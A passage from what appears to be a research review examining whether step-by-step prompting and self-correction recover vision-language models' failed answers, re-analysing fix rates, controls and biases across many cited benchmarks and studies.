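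Later work on text models found the same imbalance. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) challenged each model's answer with a second message, such as "Are you sure?". The two models switched from a right answer to a wrong one 42% and 43% of the time, but from a wrong answer to the right one only 12.5% and 14% of the time. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) repeated "Think again" over nine turns, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on mathematics questions fell from 40.7% to as low as 30.1%.

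*More Yap Less Meaning* (Igitkhanian and Arakelyan, 2026) measured how much models improve when told only that their previous answer was incorrect. Small text models first retried questions they had failed with a tip that the model had written after seeing the correct answer. Accuracy rose by 4.4 points on average. With only a statement that the previous answer was incorrect, it rose by 2.45 points. The two averages may not cover exactly the same tests, but knowing the first answer was wrong appears to account for a good part of the gain. This information helped most when few other answers were possible. The paper reports that it raised accuracy by an average of 4.8 points on yes/no questions about sport and 1.0 on the GSM8K word problems, whose answers are numbers.

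Vision-language models rarely correct themselves when asked. In *Sherlock*, Ding and Zhang (2025) tested two reasoning models, LLaVA-CoT and VL-Rethinker. Asking the models to improve their answers or showing them criticism from another model did not meaningfully raise their accuracy, which sometimes fell. When Ding and Zhang replaced one reasoning step with a faulty one and let the models continue, only about 10% of the continuations on MathVista contained a word such as "wait" or "however" that might signal second thoughts.

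A retry can fix fewer failures than a fresh run would. In *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*, Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026) added "Wait" after the answers of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and let the model continue. Of all answers, 0.3% changed from wrong to right and 0.2% from right to wrong. Since the model was 79.8% accurate, the retry fixed about 1.5% of its wrong answers. The researchers also observe that a model answering the same question several times during training often gives both right and wrong answers. In the retry, the model could see its first answer and mostly repeated it. It therefore doesn't follow that failures are deep if a retry fixes few of them, or shallow if a hint fixes many.

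### The controls a study needs

Step-by-step prompting is a fresh attempt, so its baseline should be one too. The following controls would show how many fixes to expect without reasoning:

- Repeated runs. Researchers can select failures with one run of the direct prompt and then give those questions both prompts afresh. The direct prompt's score on the second occasion is the baseline fix rate, and the difference between the two scores is what the step-by-step prompt adds. With n direct runs of every question, r of them right, a more precise estimate is the sum of r(n − r)/(n − 1) over all questions, divided by the sum of (n − r). Both prompts need the same number of attempts. Huang and colleagues found that a method in which copies of a model debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K with nine responses, while a simple majority vote over nine separate runs scored 88.2%.

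- Neutral rewording. Several direct prompts with the same meaning show how many failures a change of phrase repairs. One is not enough, since wording can matter a great deal. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Rethink*, had Qwen2.5-VL-3B check its own answers with five different prompts, and accuracy on a set of general questions about photographs ranged from 47.2% to 52.4%. The direct prompt should also contain every instruction that the other prompt does. In one experiment that Huang and colleagues re-ran, the first prompt had not made clear that the model must use all the listed words. Once it did, the first attempt covered 81.8% of them, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%.

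- A working direct condition. Some models produce broken output when told not to reason, and repairing that output looks like fixing failures. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *ESC*, report that emotional feedback, given when a second model rejects an answer, raised Qwen2-VL-7B from 50.8% to 80.4% on a yes/no test about objects in pictures. The first score came from a model that said yes to only about 1% of the questions, judging by its other reported score. LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose first answers were normal, gained about one point. The comparison is with first answers only, so it can't separate the emotion from a plain request to try again.

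- Blank images. If a model still fixes a question when a black rectangle replaces the picture, its answer came from the wording, general knowledge or luck. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) describes a model that rejected a misleading line of reasoning because kites usually fly high, and so would not be lower than a volleyball. The correction may be right, but it need not involve looking at the image. Qi and Wang caution that a black image is itself an unusual input, so it gives only a rough measure of how much a model relies on the picture. They also tried substituting an unrelated photograph.

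- Checked labels. Reviewers should answer the questions from the images without seeing the label or the model's answer. They need to check successes as well as failures, because both can have wrong labels.

- Unselected items. Both prompts should cover a sample of questions drawn regardless of the model's results. The sample should include the kinds of question the model normally gets right, because a new prompt can do its damage there.

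Even with all these controls, the model writes more text before it answers a step-by-step prompt than a direct one. To separate the effect of the reasoning's content from the effect of its length, an experiment needs another control in which the model writes filler text of similar length.

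## Does step-by-step prompting recover answers the model had the means to give?

Two kinds of evidence suggest a shallow-answer failure: the model describes the relevant detail correctly, or it answers correctly when given the picture's content as text. Tests based on this evidence have produced very different results. Step-by-step prompting fixed about 40% of the failures in an early test based on descriptions, but raised accuracy by less than three points in a larger test from 2026. When the picture was a page of text, adding one sentence to the prompt fixed more than 80% of one model's failures.

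### LazyBench

Zhao and colleagues looked for details that models were likely to miss by finding pairs of images that differ visibly but that CLIP represents with nearly identical vectors. CLIP is an image-and-text model that many multimodal models use as their vision encoder. They wrote yes/no questions about the differences and collected those that GPT-4V got wrong on OpenAI's website. For each of the 101 images, they added three more prompts about the same detail: a multiple-choice question with three options, a short-answer question and a request for a description.

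The lazy rate is the share of failures on one of the three simpler types of question that are lazy, meaning that the model described the detail correctly. Zhao and colleagues tested eleven models, all now old. These are the direct results for the five that they later tested with a chain of thought:

| Model | Yes/no | Multiple choice | Short answer | Description | Lazy rate on yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
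| GPT-4o | 60.4% | 78.2% | 69.4% | 84.2% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4V | 28.7% | 54.5% | 55.3% | 69.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.5% | 62.4% | 58.4% | 76.2% | 70.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 34.7% | 54.5% | 48.5% | 59.3% | 62.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 34.7% | 52.5% | 45.5% | 48.5% | 53.0% |

The other six models, versions of LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen-VL, had lazy rates between 56% and 74% on the yes/no questions. The paper's lazy rates for multiple choice are too low, because they match its counts only if the lazy cases are divided by the number of yes/no failures. GPT-4o's printed rate is 37.5%, but it had 15 lazy cases among its 22 multiple-choice failures, which is 68%.

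Zhao and colleagues conclude that laziness persists in stronger models and is even more pronounced. The lazy rate is poor evidence for this because it rises when a model's descriptions improve. If success on the yes/no question were unrelated to success on the description, the lazy rate would equal the description accuracy. The two figures are within five points for GPT-4V, Claude 3 Opus and LLaVA-1.5-13B. GPT-4o has the highest lazy rate in the table but the fewest lazy cases, 30 of 101 images, because it failed fewer questions.

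Zhao and colleagues then tried their describe-then-answer prompt. For the yes/no questions, the paper's accuracies and fix rates, taken as shares of all failures, give these counts:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Failures fixed | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.4% | 71.3% | 15 of 40 (38%) | 4 of 61 (7%) |
| GPT-4V | 28.7% | 52.5% | 30 of 72 (42%) | 6 of 29 (21%) |
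| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.5% | 64.4% | 22 of 50 (44%) | 8 of 51 (16%) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 34.7% | 52.5% | 27 of 66 (41%) | 9 of 35 (26%) |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 34.7% | 50.5% | 24 of 66 (36%) | 8 of 35 (23%) |

In total, the prompt fixed 118 of 294 failures (40%) and made 35 of 211 right answers wrong (17%). The gains were smaller on multiple choice, ranging from 1 point for LLaVA-1.5-13B to about 12 for GPT-4V.

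The correct answer to every yes/no question in LazyBench is "no", so any prompt that makes a model say "no" more often will fix failures. Many models lean towards "yes". *VaPR* (2025) found that versions of LLaVA-v1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL favoured "yes" on a benchmark of paired questions and images, even where the correct answer was "no".

Zhao and colleagues tested for this bias with two more sets of questions. One set had nothing to do with the image, and GPT-4V correctly said "no" to 92% of those questions, so it was not agreeing with everything. The other set asked about the same details as the original questions, but the correct answer was "yes". GPT-4V said "yes" to 64% of these, compared with 71% of the originals, where "yes" was wrong. For Claude 3 Opus, the figures were 57% and 65%. So neither model's direct answers separated true statements about these details from false ones.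 GPT-4o did much better, saying "yes" to 81% of the questions where that was correct and 40% of those where it was wrong.

Zhao and colleagues take these results as evidence that laziness differs from a bias towards one answer, but a model that says "yes" to anything plausible about the picture would produce the same pattern. They report results on the reversed questions only for direct answers, so it is unclear whether describing the picture first made the models more accurate or just more likely to say "no".

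They also looked for laziness in a sample they had not selected for failure. On 1,000 yes/no questions from VQA-v2, a standard set of questions about photographs, LLaVA-1.5-13B gave 192 wrong answers. It described the relevant detail correctly in 79 of those cases, or 41%. An OpenAI model wrote the description requests and graded the replies. Some requests contained a hint, such as one that asked LLaVA to describe whether a cat was "really" wearing a necktie.

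### Which answers a study starts from

LazyBench begins with yes/no questions that a model failed, which makes descriptions look good by comparison. Han, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch*, began with descriptions and found the yes/no answers more reliable. They asked LLaVA-v1.5-7B for detailed captions, turned the claims in them into yes/no questions and checked 100 of the answers by hand. In one case the caption mentioned a potted plant on the floor, but the model said "no" when asked whether there was one. Of the "no" answers, 94% were correct when the question was whether an object was present, 80% when it was about attributes and 77% when it was about relations.

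The two results are compatible because a model has many more chances to invent something in a long caption than when asked to describe one cap. Each study also drew its questions from the cases where errors were expected.

Fan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tinted Frames*, kept only questions that a model had answered correctly in open form. They had GPT-5.1 rewrite each one as a yes/no question and a multiple-choice question, and counted the model as inconsistent if it got either version wrong. Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and GLM-4.1V were inconsistent on more than 15% of the questions drawn from GQA, another large set of questions about photographs. That rate includes any errors the model would also have made if asked the open question again, and it leaves out questions that a model gets right only in yes/no form.

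Fan and colleagues tested something close to Zhao and colleagues' idea that a short answer allows only a quick glance at the image. They measured attention weights, which set how much each token draws on the others in each layer of a model. With open questions about GQA images, 19% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's attention to the image fell on the relevant object, compared with 12% to 13% with yes/no and multiple-choice questions.

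The researchers then rescaled the attention weights towards the open-question level while the model answered the other two kinds of question. On V*, a test of small details in high-resolution images, accuracy rose by 1.6 to 2.9 points. On GQA it rose by about 1.3 points when they redirected attention to the object and by 0.2 when they only increased attention to the whole image. These small gains suggest that misplaced attention explains only a minor part of the errors, although Fan and colleagues call it the principal cause. The method crudely applies the same factor to every layer, and a finer one might recover more.

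### Describing and deciding

Wu and Latecki (2026), in *Describe, Don't Decide*, avoided selecting on either side by asking about every item both ways. They tested eight open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 670 GQA questions about whether two things in a photograph have the same colour or material. Each model first answered directly. In separate conversations, it then named the colour or material of each thing without seeing the original question. Under a fixed rule, the answer was "same" if the two words matched and "different" otherwise. InternVL3, for example, answered directly that a frisbee and a dress were the same colour, but described the frisbee as white and the dress as red.

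The models gave 1,679 wrong direct answers in total. Their own descriptions led to the right answer in 1,113 of those cases (66.3%). Replacing every direct answer with the one based on the description would also have made 283 of the 3,681 right answers wrong (7.7%).

The 66.3% somewhat overstates how often the models had described both things correctly, because any two different words produce the answer "different". Wu and Latecki compared the corrected cases with GQA's annotations, and both descriptions matched in 71.6% of them. By that strict count, the models had described both things correctly in about half of the cases where their direct answer was wrong. Some of the other descriptions were probably acceptable too, since most of the models often agreed on a word that differed from the annotation.

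The direct answers were heavily biased toward one reply. Qwen3.5-9B was right on 97.0% of the pairs that differed but only 25.6% of those that matched. InternVL3.5-8B had the opposite bias and was right on 51.8% of the differing pairs and 76.2% of the matching ones. When Wu and Latecki asked about the same pair twice, once with "same" and once with "different", the models gave contradictory answers 31.4% of the time.

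The strongest commercial models may do this less. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025, since updated with newer models) gave models statements about images and the negation of each statement. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro contradicted themselves on fewer than 10% of the pairs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on as many as 87%. Random guessing would produce contradictions on 50%.

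Wu and Latecki gave models a better view of two objects by cropping them, enlarging them and showing them side by side, but accuracy rose only from 68.2% to 69.3%. Using the models' descriptions of the original image raised accuracy on the same questions to 83.8%.

They also compared several prompts on a wider set of 957 comparison questions, which includes the 670:

| How the model answers | Mean accuracy of the eight models |
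|---|---|
| Directly | 72.4% |
| Describes each object, then answers in the same reply | 72.5% |
| Reasons step by step | 75.2% |
| Describes each object separately, then a rule compares the words | 83.2% |

The prompt in the second row is close to the LazyBench prompt, yet the gain is only 0.1 points. Even the 2.8-point gain from step-by-step prompting depends on how the researchers read the replies. The rule they specified first accepted only a final line in the requested format, and under that rule step-by-step accuracy was 72.1%, slightly below the accuracy of direct answers. Always answering "different" would have scored 76.8%. Using Qwen3.5-9B's built-in reasoning mode lowered its accuracy by 3.1 points, although the model generated nearly 600 tokens per question.

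These accuracies imply a fix rate of at least 10% for step-by-step prompting. But the models had described enough to answer far more questions than they got right with this prompt.

In a further experiment, Wu and Latecki put a model's own descriptions into the prompt and asked the original question again. With the image still present, seven models followed their descriptions 92.2% of the time when these agreed with the direct answer, but 78.7% of the time when they did not. Accuracy rose from 73.2% to 79.9% with the image, to 86.3% with a grey rectangle in its place, and to 88.1% with no image at all. Wu and Latecki conclude that the bias arises when a model answers with the image present. If so, writing the descriptions down first won't remove it, because the image is still there when the model answers.

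Zhao and colleagues' larger gains may come from their choice of questions, which were picked because GPT-4V had failed them. Models had much more room to improve on these questions, and answering "no" more often could only raise their scores. The short explanations that many benchmarks now request seem to make little difference either. *WorldBench* (2026), a multiple-choice test of visual reasoning, asks for a brief explanation before the answer, which gave only slightly higher accuracy than asking for the answer first.

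### When correct descriptions are not enough

Comparing two colours takes almost no reasoning once a model has named them. On questions that take much more, a model can report every fact correctly and still be unable to answer. In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, Dai, Wang and Xie (2026) showed models a grid of cards, each listing an item's cost, weight, colour, type and compatibility with other items. The models had to choose a set of items that stayed within the budget and met every other condition.

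Gemma-3-27B read every card correctly when it saw them one at a time, but chose a valid set only 19.75% of the time when shown a grid of eight. Reading single cards is easier than reading a full grid, so Dai and colleagues also asked four models about each card while showing the whole grid. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered all of these questions correctly for 362 of the 400 eight-card grids, but chose a valid set for only 5.8% of those grids.

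Qwen2.5-VL-7B picked out the right items 97.5% of the time when the prompt described them by their attributes, compared with 12.25% when it had to work out a valid set itself, so finding the items was not the main difficulty. Giving Gemma-3-27B the facts as text raised its score only to 33.5%. Most of its failures were therefore due to reasoning rather than shallow answering.

### When the picture is a page of text

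The second kind of evidence is a correct answer when the model gets the content as text. It is easiest to collect when the picture contains only text. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, gave seven models the same questions as ordinary text and as an image of that text. Five of their seven benchmarks used black letters on a white background, and the other two used real scientific papers and Wikipedia pages.

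The largest gaps were on the GSM8K word problems. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 93.56% of them when they were presented as text and 30.71% when they were presented as images. Its replies averaged 617 characters for text and 32 for images. In one problem, a hiker wants to average 4 miles per hour over a 12-mile trail and has covered 6 miles in the first two hours. Given the text, the model worked out that she had one hour left to walk the other 6 miles, so she needed to walk at 6 miles per hour. Given the image, it wrote only a wrong answer, 12.

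Qwen3-VL-8B could read the images. It solved 94.77% of the problems when it first transcribed each image and then received its own transcription as a text question. So it passed both tests for a shallow-answer failure on most of these problems. But it wrote out its reasoning in the text test, so passing that test does not show that it could have produced the answers directly.

Sun and colleagues conclude that image input makes models reluctant to reason, and that this is the main cause of the gap. Some of their own results fit poorly with that explanation:

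- InternVL3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 78.01% with text to 42.53% with images, but its replies to images were slightly longer, at 142 words against 131. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, it averaged 122 words for images and 5 for text, often because it transcribed the image first. It still did worse with the images.
- Pixtral-12B solved only 3.79% of the GSM8K problems as plain text. Its replies were short there too, averaging 115 characters, against 22 for images. Images cannot have been the only cause of its short answers.
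- Qwen2.5-VL-32B solved 94.92% when the image contained both the problem and the instructions, but 4.47% when the instructions came as text beside the image.

The instructions may be part of the cause. The model had to put only the final answer inside a pair of tags. It could still reason before the tags, but this wording could easily lead a model to answer immediately.

In some cases, the gap disappears or reverses. GPT-5.2 and InternVL3.5-8B did as well on GSM8K with images as with text. On questions about scientific papers, GPT-5.2 scored 51.92% with the extracted text and 77.25% with images of the pages. Sun and colleagues suggest that real documents resemble the models' training data more closely than artificial images of text do.

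Sun and colleagues sorted 5,245 model errors into categories, using labels that GPT-5.2 proposed and people reviewed. Calculation errors made up 16.7% of the errors with images and 11.1% with text, while the shares of reasoning and factual errors hardly changed. They infer that images leave a model's knowledge and logic intact but suppress the working that would catch arithmetic mistakes.

This is weak evidence, as parts of the paper's appendix show. The difference in calculation errors was not statistically significant in a comparison of the same models on the same benchmarks. People and GPT-5.2 agreed only moderately on the labels. The number of reasoning errors can also rise while their share stays the same, if a model makes more errors overall with images.

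### One added sentence

A more direct test was to ask for reasoning. Sun and colleagues added "Please think step-by-step." to the text inside the image and ran six open models on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems. The last column applies the limits on the fix rate that follow from two accuracies:

| Model | Text | Image | Image with the added sentence | Possible fix rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.56% | 30.71% | 86.96% | 81% to 100% |
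| Pixtral-12B | 3.79% | 8.11% | 73.24% | 71% to 80% |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.01% | 42.53% | 70.58% | 49% to 100% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.48% | 24.79% | 40.41% | 21% to 54% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.30% | 95.30% | 95.53% | 5% to 100% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.07% | 94.92% | 95.07% | 3% to 100% |

Step-by-step prompting turned at least 81% of Qwen3-VL-8B's failures into right answers, and between 71% and 80% of Pixtral-12B's. Chance variation between runs cannot explain this, since a repeat run would be expected to fix at most 31% of Qwen3-VL-8B's failures and 8% of Pixtral-12B's. Guessing would rarely help either, since the answers are numbers. InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B hardly changed because they had so few failures to fix, and their accuracies put only wide limits on the share of those failures that were fixed.

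Sun and colleagues call these comparisons descriptive because the runs with the added sentence also differed from the original ones in decoding (how the model picks its tokens) and in how the researchers drew the text. In another of their experiments, font alone changed accuracy by up to 38 points. The added sentence is still the most likely reason for gains of 56 and 65 points, but the other changes may have affected the exact fix rates.

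Pixtral-12B's result also exposes a weakness in the text test. A wrong answer to the text version doesn't show that a model can't do the reasoning if the model didn't try to reason. Pixtral-12B scored only 3.79% on plain text, but it solved most of the problems once the prompt asked for steps.

This helps explain the contrast with the colour comparisons. A word problem requires several intermediate results, which a model can't write down if it answers with a single number. Comparing two colours requires only the colours themselves, and the models often failed because of how they chose between "same" and "different".

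### Training instead of prompting

Sun and colleagues also tried to change the models' behavior through training. They collected a model's own solutions to text problems, kept the ones with correct answers, and trained the same model to produce those solutions when given the problems as images. They call this self-distillation because the model learns from its own output. The training used only about 7,000 examples and two passes through the data, and it left the vision encoder unchanged.

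After training, Qwen3-VL-8B solved 92.72% of the GSM8K images, up from 30.71% and close to its text score. It correctly answered at least 89% of the images it had previously failed. Its average reply to an image grew from 4 words to 110. In a related run that also trained the vision encoder, accuracy was 91.28% with all the training solutions and 92.57% with only the correct ones, so filtering out the incorrect ones made little difference. The model seems to have learned mainly to write out its steps, which leaves open whether the answers were already in the model.

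Training on GSM8K also raised InternVL3-8B's MMLU score from 33.93% to 68.00% with images and from 59.83% to 75.16% with text. Its replies to the text questions averaged 5 words before training and 120 after, so short answers had probably been lowering its accuracy on text as well.

Sun and colleagues describe their evidence on the cause as "correlational and intervention-based" rather than fully causal. Other mechanisms could contribute to the gap, and their experiments do not cleanly separate them. The training teaches a model to write longer answers, but it also familiarises the model with images of text. Qwen3-VL-8B still reached 85.29% when they trained only its vision encoder. They ran each training experiment only once.

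The gains did not extend to every kind of image. MMMU-Pro is a set of university-level questions with figures, and no model's accuracy changed significantly on a version that shows the whole question as an image. Qwen3-VL-8B was already writing about 1,580 words per answer there before the training, so short answers were not limiting its accuracy.

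## On which visual tasks does step-by-step prompting help or harm?

Step-by-step prompting tends to help when a question about an image requires calculation or several deductions. It tends to make little difference, or do slight harm, when the model only has to find, count or locate things. Most of the evidence comes from models released in 2024 and 2025. Some results from 2026 are more extreme. Reasoning raised one OpenAI model's accuracy by more than 40 points on a set of visual puzzles and real-world questions, but lowered the average accuracy of five models by about 20 points on questions about objects missing from the picture.

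### Perception and reasoning

In an early comparison, *MME-CoT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested direct and step-by-step prompts on 837 reasoning questions and 293 perception questions, which ask for little more than recognising what is in an image. InternVL2.5-8B lost the most on perception, falling from 64.2% with the direct prompt to 57.3% with the step-by-step prompt. GPT-4o lost 1.0 point on perception, or about three questions, and gained 5.1 points on reasoning.

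Five of the 14 models wrote out their reasoning even when told to answer directly, so the difference between their two scores doesn't measure the effect of reasoning. Of the other nine, seven did worse on perception with step-by-step prompting, and four did worse on the reasoning questions too.

The way Jiang and colleagues sorted the questions may exaggerate the contrast. They first divided the questions partly by whether step-by-step prompting helped GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-7B, and experts then reviewed each one. Even so, step-by-step prompting lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's score on the reasoning questions by 4.8 points.

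Jin and colleagues split perception and reasoning into 12 tasks, most with 200 questions drawn from existing benchmarks. These are the clearest average changes for their 14 non-reasoning models:

| Task | Change with step-by-step prompting |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | +6.1 points |
| Questions about several images | +4.9 |
| Science | +2.9 |
| Questions that need general knowledge | −3.3 |
| Visual grounding (giving the coordinates of a described object) | −4.6 |
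| Counting objects | −4.8 |

Step-by-step prompting often helped larger models on logical and algorithmic puzzles but often hurt smaller ones. When given several images, the models tended to describe each one and then reason from the descriptions. Jin and colleagues suggest that the extra steps are unnecessary or even distracting on the tasks where performance fell.

The averages are less certain than they look. Each model answered each question once per prompt, with random sampling. A 4.8-point change on 200 questions is about ten answers. If a fifth of the results differed between the two prompts, then by Kotawala's formula it would take about 670 questions to detect a change of that size in a single model. Averaging over 14 models helps, but they all answered the same 200 questions. Both grounding prompts also give conflicting instructions about answer format, so part of that loss may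 come from formatting.

Jin and colleagues also compared six original models with versions of them trained to reason. The five open pairs showed only modest gains overall, which the researchers put down to training that concentrated on mathematics. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking did much better and beat the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash by 24.7 points on algorithmic puzzles. These comparisons reflect everything the extra training changed, so they don't measure the effect of a prompt.

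### Separating the visual steps from the textual ones

Jin and colleagues broke mathematical and logical problems into smaller questions, called probes, to find out which part of a problem was hardest. Visual probes require the image, such as judging whether two shapes in a figure are similar. Textual probes require only facts already taken from the image, such as solving an equation. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the probes and GPT-4.1 checked them. In a manual check, 93.0% of the mathematical probes and 88.5% of the logical ones were sound.

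Models scored about 20 points lower on the visual probes than on the textual ones, and their visual scores correlated more closely with accuracy on the full problems than their textual scores did. This fits the pattern across tasks, because written steps let a model do more algebra and deduction, which it already handles better than the visual part. However, the size of the gap depends on which sub-questions o4-mini wrote, and the correlation doesn't prove that visual errors caused the failures.

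*Look Light, Think Heavy* then divided chains of thought into ten equal parts and used GPT-4.1 to look for two kinds of reflection in each. Verbal reflection, in which the model questions its own reasoning, became more frequent until about the middle of the chain and then declined. Visual reflection, in which the model reconsiders what it saw, declined steadily. The reasoning model Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking also shifted its attention from the image to the text it had written.

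Neither result shows that the models neglected the image when they needed it. GPT-4.1 was instructed to count describing part of the image as visual reflection, even if the reply expresses no doubt. A model that sensibly described a figure first and then did the algebra would therefore show the same decline. Attention to the image also tends to fall as a reply grows, because attention is spread over more tokens.

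A further test by Jin and colleagues gives better evidence of a weakness. When they covered essential parts of the images with mosaics, reasoning models expressed more doubt about the image and their reasoning but still rarely declined to answer.

### Spatial questions

Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 13 benchmarks of questions about position, depth and orientation. They report in *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* that step-by-step prompting lowered accuracy by about 3% on average. From the paper's detailed results for eight general-purpose models, the mean loss works out to 2.1 percentage points, or 3.6% of their accuracy when answering directly.

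Two of those eight, InternVL3-8B and LLaVA-1.6-7B, scored only 42.8% and 38.3% with the direct prompt, close to the 38.8% expected from random guessing, so their results provide little evidence about reasoning. The largest loss, 4.5 points for InternVL3.5-38B, comes mostly from two benchmarks. On one of them, MMSIBench, the model scored 12.7% with reasoning, about half of what most models scored without seeing the images. Many of its replies probably contained no usable answer.

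Kancheti and colleagues also tested eight reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Six did better with the direct prompt, by 0.1 to 1.8 points. GThinker scored 62.5% with reasoning but only 39.4% with the direct prompt, where it often produced a tool-call marker followed by blank lines until it reached the length limit. These scores imply a fix rate of at least 38%, but reasoning had mainly restored normal output.

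Seven of the eight reasoning models scored below the 62.7% that Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached with the direct prompt. Kancheti and colleagues take this as a failure of the training. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 59.7% with step-by-step prompting, and six of the eight reasoning models beat that. The training seems to have recovered much of what the model lost by writing out the steps, without improving on the original model's direct answers.

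Step-by-step prompting changed the scores of OpenAI's models very little. GPT-4o gained 0.5 points, GPT-5 lost 0.7 and GPT-5-nano lost 1.2, the largest difference among the five GPT models. The direct prompt didn't forbid reasoning, so the GPT-5 models may have used hidden reasoning under both prompts.

### The blank-image test

Kancheti and colleagues next replaced every picture with a plain grey one. With the usual answer options, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored near chance under either prompt. Seven of the eight reasoning models scored between 41% and 44%, so they could get some answers right from the questions alone.

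The researchers then added the option "Cannot determine from the image", which was now the right answer to every question. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose it 76.4% of the time when it answered directly and 43.4% of the time when it reasoned step by step. So reasoning turned at least 43% of its correct direct answers into wrong ones. Seven of the reasoning models scored 36% or less, and GThinker scored 5.6%. When asked where a cave was in relation to some trees, the reasoning model ViGoRL gave coordinates in the blank image and answered that the cave was below the trees.

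The reasoning prompt made Qwen much less likely to respond that it could not see the answer. It lowered Qwen's score by 33 points on the blank images and by 3 points on the real ones. The blank-image test doesn't measure how often a model invents details when it has a real picture.

Some of the instructions may have lowered the scores too. ViGoRL's own prompt tells the model to choose the most relevant option if the answer is unclear, and OmniSpatial's benchmark prompt forbids the reply "insufficient information". Under the judge model's published instructions, "cannot determine" counts as no answer. Unless the researchers changed those instructions for this test, a correct reply of this kind may have counted as wrong if it left out the option's letter.

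### What a small average can hide

Reasoning can change far more than 3% of the results and still produce a net loss of only 3 points. Suppose Qwen2.5-VL-7B's fix rate on the real spatial questions was 30%. To end up at 59.7% accuracy, it would have had to break 23% of its right answers. Out of 1,000 questions, that would be 112 fixes and 142 breaks, or changes to about a quarter of the results. Kancheti and colleagues don't report these counts, but changes on this scale do occur. Gemma-3-4b's results changed on 40% of the 440 spatial questions described earlier.

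Gains and losses also cancel between benchmarks. These are some of the changes, in percentage points, behind two of the small averages in the spatial study:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| SAT | +4.3 | +3.7 |
| SpatialBench | +0.7 | +5.0 |
| V*Bench | +3.7 | −2.1 |
| RealWorldQA | −3.0 | +2.8 |
| OmniSpatial | −0.7 | −4.8 |
| BLINK | −3.6 | −7.6 |
| Average of all 13 | +0.5 | −0.6 |

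Chance may explain several of these changes. V*Bench has only 191 questions, so GPT-4o's gain there amounts to seven answers. Chance is a less likely explanation for Qwen's loss of 7.6 points on BLINK, which has about 1,900 questions, because that loss amounts to over 140 answers.

Even taken together, the benchmark scores barely narrow down the fix rate. GPT-4o's scores are consistent with about 1% of answers fixed and 1% broken, but also with about 31% fixed and 31% broken. Reasoning hardly matters in the first case, but in the second a user who knew when to switch it on could gain a great deal.

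### When the question is misleading

The effect of reasoning can depend on the question even when the picture stays the same. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PVFH-Bench*, wrote four questions for each of 258 photographs. In one photograph, a person is holding a newspaper, and there is no magazine. A model can go wrong by taking the newspaper for a magazine, or by accepting a question that assumes a magazine is there. For the questions about where an absent object is, the correct response is to point out that it isn't in the picture. These are the average scores of the five models that the researchers tested with and without reasoning:

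| Question | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Is the newspaper in the image? | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| Is the magazine in the image? | 79.3% | 81.2% |
| Where is some unrelated absent object? | 84.7% | 74.4% |
| Where is the magazine? | 60.9% | 40.2% |

Reasoning slightly improved answers to questions about whether the lookalike object was present. When the question assumed the object was present, reasoning turned at least a third of the right answers into wrong ones. More than two-thirds of the reasoning models' errors on these questions came on photographs where the same model had correctly answered that the object was absent. The models could evidently recognize that the object was absent, at least when asked directly, but still accepted the question's false assumption.

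The exact size of the loss is uncertain, partly because the "reasoning" versions of the two Qwen3-VL models are separately trained models. Grading also affects the scores, because some replies correct the question and then answer it anyway. When Wang and colleagues had a second model regrade the answers given without reasoning, Seed-2.0-Lite's score on the last question fell from 68.6% to 54.3%. They did not regrade the answers given with reasoning, so that model's apparent loss of 16 points may be mostly due to grading. The largest loss, Qwen3.5-Plus's drop from 74.8% to 36.8%, is more certain because its score without reasoning hardly changed under the second grader.

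Two of the models, Seed-2.0-Lite and Seed-2.0-Mini, have adjustable reasoning effort. Wang and colleagues tried settings from minimal to high and found no steady improvement on any of the four questions.

### Newer models and higher effort

More effort can also produce large gains. *Game2Real-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) combines 1,000 questions about visual games and puzzles with 400 about real scenes. GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model that came before GPT-6, scored 28.3% without reasoning and 69.8% with it. Its fix rate must have been between 58% and 97%, whereas repeating the test without reasoning should fix at most 28% of the failures. Smaller models gained less, with increases of 11.1 points for Gemma4-31B, 6.2 for Qwen3.5-2B and 6.0 for Step3-VL-10B.

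Many of the games have explicit rules, so a model can write down the state of the board and update it move by move. Liu and colleagues suggest that stronger models make better use of the extra steps, while weaker ones may misread the image at the start. They give only overall scores for the runs without reasoning, so in principle GPT-5.6-Sol's whole gain could have come from the games, with no improvement on real scenes.

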